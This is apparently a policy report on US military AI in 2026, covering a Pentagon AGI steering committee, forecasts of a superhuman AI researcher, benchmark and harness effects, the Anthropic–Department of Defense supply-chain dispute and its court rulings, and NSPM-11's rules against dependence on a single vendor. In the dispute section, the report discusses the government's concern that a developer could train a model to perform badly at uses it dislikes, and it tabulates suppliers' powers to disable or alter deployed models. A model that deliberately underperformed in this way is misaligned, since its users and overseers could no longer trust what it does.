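The members must write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems that are "more advanced than any existing" ones, and analyse forecasts of how the technology will develop. They must also assess what adversaries might do with advanced AI, propose defences, and study how commanders would keep control of it. Their strategy must estimate the money, staff and infrastructure needed, and set measurable goals that can guide budgets.

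Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence, which the law doesn't define. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses IBM's definition, which is AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The committee will need its own definition before it can compare forecasts, because people who give different dates may be predicting different things.

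The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

The Pentagon's AI futures committee has produced nothing public so far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The department doesn't have to announce either fact, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that nothing is happening. The law provides no staff or budget, which is a better reason for doubt. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may delegate the work to junior officials, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements.

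Senator Jim Banks, who later co-wrote the bill on insider threats, tried to prevent this. In a March letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked for a briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee. Several are about measurement, such as how far China's capabilities lag or how to detect a secret data centre. The question that most needs a forecast is whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead.

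### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks such AI is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

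Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores since October 2025, up from about 15 before. METR guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed.

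The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. But when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, its estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The same calculation gives anything from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.5. Outsiders also can't check METR's important conclusion that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, because METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

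The result surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They then tried several other methods, which mostly gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The forecasters also want companies to pause or slow frontier development, so they have a reason to stress urgency, though they may want this because they believe the forecast.

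### Why 2027 and 2040 can both be right

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for "full automation". Erdil therefore considers an earlier date as likely as a later one. Full automation presumably includes physical work such as repairing engines, so AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still leave much other work to people until 2040.

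Erdil puts the chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers could keep making large gains with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks they probably could, and that limitations such as slow learning would disappear as research accelerated.

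Neither forecast is about military capability. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Armed forces have even more reason to expect a delay between a milestone and its effects, except perhaps in cyber operations.

### How the forecasts have changed

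The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight change and somewhat more confidence. A sharp revision followed less than three months later. A ministry that tied its budget to these dates would have had to revise it three times in a year.

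Unlike many forecasters, the group checks its own work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure later raised to 75%. The group had expected a score of 85% on a leading software benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. This record supports taking the group seriously about the direction of progress, but not relying on it for a particular year.

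### How ARC-AGI-3 defeats a trend line

Test scores are easier to forecast than the arrival of a superhuman researcher, but they can change abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
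|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best frontier models | Under 1% | None reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the adapted one from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). ARC Prize's November results appear in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

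In March there was no upward trend, so a planner who forecast from past scores would have been far too pessimistic. By September the score on the standard setup was rising by about ten points a month. Extending that trend would have put the score near 90% by mid-November, but the actual score was 70.3%.

The setup, or "harness", is the software that passes information to the model and stores its notes. Changing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while the newer model gained fewer than eight points on the standard setup. A forecast of a test score is therefore almost meaningless unless it specifies the setup. A planner estimating what an adversary could do should use the higher score, since a capable adversary will build its own tools. A buyer should use the score from the setup its own staff will have.

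### What the forecasting contests show

AI is also getting better at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had grown from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 17.7 in early 2025 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 it had shrunk to 1.25, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted a wider gap.

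Results from other contests are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents have probably matched skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the finding comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems then took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup. However, four of the ten professionals in Wilson's comparison beat every individual bot.

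These contests test forecasts on questions that are settled within months, so they are weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict when full automation will arrive. But they suggest how the committee could work. Bots could cheaply update the odds on hundreds of short-term questions, such as whether a Chinese developer will release a certain kind of model by June. The committee should also choose forecasters by their record, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

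### The January strategy: adopt faster

The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued in January 2026, relies less on prediction and aims to get new AI into use sooner. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by Congress's auditors, says that the strategy set new timelines for development, called for an "AI first" force and required the department to measure how new AI affects missions. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

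A strong argument for this approach is that a force that can install a new model within a month doesn't need to know in 2027 which model will be best in 2030. It can test models when they appear, so a bad forecast does it very little harm. Ukraine's Delta benefited from this kind of speed.

Buying quickly doesn't help when the slow part isn't software. A quick contract won't add electrical power to a finished ship, and replacing cryptography takes years however fast the ministry buys the new version. Quick buying also doesn't help planners decide which threats to prepare for. Even a rough forecast is valuable for these decisions, because waiting for certainty means acting too late. Forecasting fails when planners treat one date as a fact, or buy equipment that is useful only if the date is right.

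Fast adoption also requires people to check what the department is adopting. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The law that created the steering committee requires a standard way to assess AI models, but not until June 2027. Assessments of the major systems already in use are due by 1 January 2028, the day after the committee ends. The department has not always adopted AI quickly, either. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil nearly eight months after the strategy.

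### A five-year example

Suppose a ministry plans to buy 50 patrol boats between 2027 and 2031. The boats can sail with or without a crew, and an AI component identifies other vessels and suggests routes. The programme and its costs are invented.

In the slow scenario, the AI recognises ships reliably by 2031, but a sailor must still be aboard to handle breakdowns and unusual encounters. In the fast scenario, AI outperforms human experts by 2029. One person ashore can then supervise ten boats, and hostile groups can use similar AI to search the boats' software for flaws.

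| Choice | Slow scenario | Fast scenario | When to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the AI separately from the boats | Lets the ministry drop a poor supplier | Lets it install better models often | 2027 |
| Add spare power, cooling and space | Mostly unused | Avoids rebuilding the boats | 2027 |
| Record and label video at sea for tests | Shows whether an update is better | Makes frequent updates safer | 2027 |
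| Leave out the crew cabins | Requires an expensive refit | Saves money | After trials |
| Sign a five-year licence for one model | May be cheaper | Soon obsolete | Avoid |

The first three choices hold in both scenarios. Spare power and cooling would cost $200,000 a boat, or $10 million in all. Without them, the fast scenario would require a refit costing $2 million a boat, or $100 million in all. The spare capacity is therefore worth buying if the chance of the fast scenario is above 10%. Erdil's estimate of 20% and Kokotajlo's of 50% or more are for a similar event, and both exceed that threshold.

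The disagreement between the forecasters does matter for the cabins. Leaving them out would save $60 million in the fast scenario, but adding them later would cost $60 million in the slow one, so the break-even chance of the fast scenario is 50%. The ministry can avoid relying on either forecaster by ordering the first ten boats with cabins and postponing the decision on the other 40.

To make the AI replaceable, the ministry owns the interface, which is the set of rules for what data the AI takes in and returns. The AI receives images and radar tracks and returns a label, a confidence score and a suggested route. Separate, simpler software steers the boat and rejects any route that would run it aground. A new model must first beat the old one on video that no supplier has seen, then complete a month of trials on two boats. The old model stays on board in case the new one fails.

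Staff check three signposts every three months:

1. **An outside evaluator confirms that AI has replaced the human researchers at a leading developer.** This points to the fast scenario. The ministry holds a full review in December 2027, when the AI Futures Project's forecast will have come true or failed.
2. **An open-weight model beats the boats' current AI on the ministry's private video.** The ministry tests it as a replacement and assumes that adversaries can use it too.
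3. **Two boats complete 30 days at sea without human help.** If they manage this by the second full review, in June 2029, the ministry leaves the cabins out of the remaining boats.

A good signpost is an event that is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the other. Erdil expects that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, presumably agrees. If both happen, the ministry will have learned little about which forecaster is right, but if neither does, it should put more weight on the slow scenario.

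The steering committee could use signposts in the same way. Its report is due eleven months before anyone can say whether the superhuman researcher arrived in 2027, and the law doesn't require a second report. If the members published their signposts in January, they could check the results at the committee's last meeting and revise their advice.

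## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the Department of Defense dropped Anthropic's Claude, the model it relied on most, because it and Anthropic could not agree on what the military was allowed to do with it. Claude had passed the department's security checks, and its government users liked it, according to the company. Defence planners could not have foreseen the loss from even a perfect forecast of what AI can do.

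### How Claude reached classified networks

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in summer 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best account of those years is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It also spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to work on Top Secret projects.

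Anthropic gave defence customers looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 these customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

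### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

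On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers security, and it bars or limits the supplier's use in defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

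Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Department of Defense and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed him to give companies that order.

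Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

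In May the department signed agreements with eight other companies. It confused contractors that summer by sending them a letter in July and then partly reversing it.

### Two laws and two courts

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the second is broader, as Tannenbaum explains in *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues*. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which is why it won one challenge and lost the other.

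| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
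| Main ruling | Found it unlawful on 27 August | Upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |
| Position in early December | Set aside, unless the government wins an appeal | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond section 3252, which she read as aimed at hidden sabotage and not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. Officials had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the department's records contained no discussion of any. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling doesn't require the department to buy Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing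 another supplier. The government will probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The appeals court had shown in April that it was leaning towards the government when it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

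Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report, quotes the main passages. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

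The two courts disagreed about free speech. The California court found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while the appeals court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. This may be partly because they were reviewing different actions. The California case included the angry social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, which are the clearest evidence of retaliation.

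On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. That article appeared on 20 November, and the court seems not to have decided by early December. Until the court acts, the second designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those that contractors run. The California ruling lifted the wider ban for most of the other agencies in the case.

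### The government's case

Armed forces answer to elected officials, and the law already limits what they may do. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected people can decide how a country defends itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". In *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026), a former US Army commander complains that the department buys access to AI models without controlling them.

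Limits that look reasonable in a contract can also cause problems in combat. A ship's crew facing a hundred incoming drones, for example, might want an AI system to fire without a person approving each shot. The crew would have no time to ask whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare under the supplier's terms. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

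Anthropic denies that it wanted any role in operations. Its head of policy testified under oath that the company offered a clause disclaiming "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the testimony. Even with this clause, the two limits would still have applied, so a commander who broke one would have breached the contract even if no one had vetoed the operation.

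The government's second argument is that Anthropic could change Claude. Michael wrote that the company might make its software stop working, and cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record linked the questions to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

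This argument weakened in court. On 17 March Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he left out this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic had given evidence that it could not access models running on the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

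The point about updates is much stronger. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the appeals court observed that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A developer that disliked a use could train the next version to perform badly at that use. The department might not notice, since even long testing can miss a weakness, as it did with Fable 5. Lawfare describes the government's concern as being about undisclosed guardrails, which are limits that a company builds into a model without telling the customer.

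But any developer could do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the argument applies equally to the models that replaced it. The government's remaining argument is that Anthropic in particular can't be trusted. A company that has openly objected to a use does have a motive to interfere with it, but it would be foolish to announce its objections first if it were planning secret sabotage.

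### Anthropic's case

Manufacturers often know better than their customers where a product will fail. Amodei told the department that Anthropic based the limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company has a good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it believes the product will kill the wrong people. It may also decline work it considers wrong, as long as the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said the department had "many other vendors", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them.

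If the Department of Defense had only refused to buy Claude, Anthropic would have lost its contract. The measures of 27 February went much further and directed companies with no role in Claude's military use to stop dealing with Anthropic. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government didn't dispute these figures.

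The evidence of retaliation comes largely from the government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. Giving interviews about contract terms is not normally a sign of espionage or sabotage. The government also kept working with Anthropic despite the designation. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling, by April the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

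Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, thought Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She had been blunter at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry association CCIA describes the ruling as a source of uncertainty for contractors.

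The dispute matters to assessors because developers will admit less often that a model is unfit for some military task if they expect to be punished for saying so. Assessors would then lose some of the most useful information a developer has, and testing could replace it only slowly and in part.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness. The company defended its limits partly on grounds of reliability, but it also told the department that giving them up would betray the purpose for which it was founded. If reliability had been the only issue, the two sides could have agreed on a test and dropped each limit once Claude passed it. As it was, a planner could not assume that a better model would end the disagreement, at least over surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly that AI works too well.

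Neither side's argument settles who should decide the limits on AI use. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz) contains two essays on the presidential memorandum that followed the dispute. In the first, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set those limits, and prefers Congress. A law against mass surveillance with AI would give Anthropic much of what it wanted without relying on a company to enforce the ban.

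In the second essay Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States will benefit from being "deprived of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies". The government's best answer is that other suppliers now know it won't accept such limits. It has also ended its reliance on a single model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael as calling that reliance a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". If so, the department could have corrected it by adding suppliers while keeping Claude. The designation itself mainly achieved deterrence, and in exchange the department gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

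### What the assessments had missed

The department checked whether Anthropic could protect secrets and whether Claude performed well. Its records show no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026, and Hegseth had already announced the designation by then.

The contract stated the two limits openly, and the department had worked under them for about two years. The immediate cause of the crisis was a change in the department's own policy. An assessor who compared Anthropic's terms with the department's current uses would therefore have found no problem. It is more useful to compare the terms with what the forces may want to do over the life of the contract. For example, a unit that buys a model to summarise drone video may want it to choose targets three years later, and the assessor should find out in advance whether the supplier would agree.

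A company's public statements are good evidence of what it will do under pressure. Amodei had written and spoken about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's policies put the limits in writing. These were much clearer evidence than any benchmark result. A company can change its position, so planners need to repeat the assessment whenever its leadership or terms change.

Assessors also need to specify which powers a supplier has over the model. The court record points to several different powers, though officials talked about Anthropic's "control" of Claude as if it were one thing.

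| What a supplier might do | Could Anthropic do it to Claude Gov on the department's systems? |
|---|---|
| Shut down or alter a running model | No, on the undisputed evidence |
| See the questions that users ask | No |
| Block a particular request as it arrives | No; the monitoring software could not intervene |
| Train the model to refuse certain requests | Yes, before delivery |
| Change how the next version behaves | Yes, but the department tests each version and decides whether to install it |
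| Stop supplying new versions | Probably, subject to the contract and the Defense Production Act |

The answers would differ for the commercial product. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic can also withdraw a commercial model from every customer at once, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. So an assessor should record which version a unit uses and whose computers it runs on, as well as the model's name.

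The last power in the table is easy to underrate because the installed model keeps working. But it doesn't improve, while adversaries move on to newer models. At the current pace of releases, an army could be using a badly outdated model within a year.

### Dependence inside contractors' products

The department got much of its access to Claude through other companies, including Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System. An official who listed only direct contracts with Anthropic would have missed this access. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over products with Anthropic-assisted work embedded in them.

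"Embedded" can mean several things. A targeting system might send every image to Claude and stop working without it. A contractor might instead have used Claude to write part of a radar's software, and the radar would work just as well after the contractor closed its account. The rules under section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its work, but Hegseth's order of 27 February made no such distinction. Some companies probably spent time and money removing Claude from places where it posed no risk.

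The majority in the appeals ruling accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by each main contractor. If examining those uses would have been so slow, the department presumably had no list of them. A buyer can get such a list by requiring each contractor to name the models in its product, say what each one does, and require the same of its subcontractors.

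### How long the move took and what it cost

Agencies that used Claude as a separate tool could drop it almost immediately. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI service the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. But the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

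The Department of Defense needed much longer. Its 180-day period ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". He expected the move to be finished by the end of the month, 209 days after the removal order. There seems to be no public confirmation that the department finished by then.

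The 90% figure is a spoken estimate from Michael, an official with a strong interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic. He didn't specify whether it referred to users, programs or volume of work. If it referred to programs, the remaining 10% could include some of the hardest to move, since teams often move the easy ones first.

Nor has the department published what the move cost. A planner can estimate the time and the main expense with simple arithmetic:

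switching time = time to find the uses + (number of systems × testing time per system ÷ number of test teams)

Suppose a hypothetical ministry has 60 systems that depend on one model. It needs six weeks to find them all, and one team needs two weeks to adapt each system to a new model and test it. With five teams, the move takes 6 + (60 × 2 ÷ 5) = 30 weeks, or 210 days, which would miss a 180-day deadline by 30 days. With an up-to-date list of its systems, the ministry could start the adaptation and testing immediately and finish in 168 days. At $20,000 per team per week, this work would cost $2.4 million. The ministry would also have to retrain users and perhaps pay for both models for a time while they ran in parallel.

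The formula assumes a suitable replacement is already available on the secure network. If it isn't, the ministry must add the time needed to approve one, which can easily exceed all the other time in the formula combined. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.

A change of model can also make staff faster or slower, but the evidence on this is poor. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But the department was trying to get rid of Claude, so its users may have been comparing new models with an old one. An unnamed official in Vincent's report said that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took the official four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as AI agents and access to email, rather than to its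 models. A ministry would have to time the same tasks with the same tools before and after a change of supplier to measure its effect on users' speed.

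## Reducing dependence on single suppliers and on foreign access

Three months after the Department of Defense ordered its staff to remove Claude, President Trump signed a directive meant to keep any one AI company from becoming so important again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, applies to the department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. Trump accuses earlier administrations in it of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and sets out seven safeguards against them.

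| Hedge | What NSPM-11 requires or allows | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Purchasing rules that quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple companies | 3 October |
| Contract terms | No company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's approval | None |
| Termination | Agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year | None |
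| Secure government computing | A roadmap, which should include high-security AI facilities | 3 September |
| Test range | Part of the same roadmap, if money is available | 3 September |
| Internal development | Agencies may customise or build AI where commercial products don't fit | None |
| Reserve of outside experts | Officials start work on creating one | 3 October |

### What the contract terms can achieve

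The rule against disabling a system is stricter than an ordinary contract term, because agencies must ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to do it. A contract can forbid a developer to switch off a model, but the developer can still do so while the model runs on its own computers. To comply, an agency would need a copy of the model on machines that the developer can't reach, as the department had with Claude Gov. Otherwise, if the developer disabled the model during an operation, the agency could only claim for breach of contract afterwards, too late to help the unit using it.

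Termination partly undermines the first hedge, because a department that drops one of its three suppliers depends more on the other two. The rule also covers subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the rule's targets as AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Nguyen, the former NSA official, calls termination the "backstop" for the ban on disabling systems. But a supplier will take the threat of termination seriously only if the government has a replacement ready.

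Under a waiver, an agency head can keep a supplier for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the decision to two White House advisers within 30 days. A year may be too short. The department took 18 months to clear Anthropic for Top Secret work. If a replacement took as long, the waiver would expire six months before the new model was ready. The memorandum leaves open whether agencies can renew a waiver.

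### Government computing, testing and experts

Government-owned computing would let an agency keep running a model after a dispute with a cloud company. The agency would need only enough to run the few systems it can't do without, and it can work out how much by listing them. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) argues that national security demand for AI already far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of government supply, that a few government-only sites are easy targets, and that the department should find secure ways to use ordinary commercial data centres. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which would gain from that advice. Even if he is right about total demand, an agency doesn't need its own computers for routine work such as travel forms.

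A test range can make it faster to change suppliers. If staff have already run a second model on the same tasks as the first, they know which tasks it fails before they have to depend on it. The memorandum also required the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods by 3 October. Shared methods would let one agency reuse another's results and save weeks of repeated work.

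The memorandum permits agencies to develop AI internally but does not require it. Few agencies could afford to train a frontier model, so they will mostly adapt existing ones, for example by training an open-weight model further on classified reports. The memorandum directs them to share the results with other agencies where possible.

The reserve would let agencies call on experts outside government when needed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) explains why agencies can't simply hire these experts in an emergency. Even fast-track hiring routinely takes three to six months, a Secret-level clearance usually takes several months more, and many AI experts in America aren't citizens and so can't get the clearances they would often need. The institute recommends clearing a pool of experts in advance and signing "zero-hour" contracts with them, which agencies could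 activate at short notice.

Many of the best candidates for the reserve work for the companies the government is trying to depend on less. If a crisis affected their employer's models, the company and the government would both need them at the same time. In a dispute between the two, they could hardly give neutral advice. Crowell & Moring also ask whether lending staff will become an informal condition of winning contracts. The reserve would be more useful if it included academics and people who have recently left the industry.

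### Progress by the October deadline

By 3 October, the clearest public progress was in the number of suppliers. On 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and a version of Grok from Starshield AI to GenAI.mil, which had offered only Google's Gemini. An official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The department had also moved most of its classified work off Claude.

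NSPM-11 probably did little to cause either change. Officials had promised in December 2025, six months before the memorandum, that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini. The department had already signed its agreements with eight companies for classified networks in May.

There is much less public evidence about the computing roadmap, the test range and the reserve. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish the roadmap or their new purchasing rules, and some of the detail belongs in a classified annex, so the lack of published information is only weak evidence that they missed the deadlines. Agencies could also easily complete the tasks formally without achieving much. For example, officials could satisfy the order to "initiate efforts" towards a reserve without recruiting anyone.

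### Counting the suppliers on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is an unusually large test of whether using several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them. According to CNAS, it had 1.7 million active users by mid-August. In September, it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These totals don't show how the work is divided among the three suppliers, which matters more than the number of suppliers.

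Economists have a simple way to adjust for this:

effective number of suppliers = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

Each s is one supplier's share of the work. With three equal shares, the answer is 3. If 80% of the work goes to Gemini and 10% to each of the other two, the answer is 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5, so the department would be only a little better off than with one supplier. These shares are invented, but the department could calculate the real ones from its own records.

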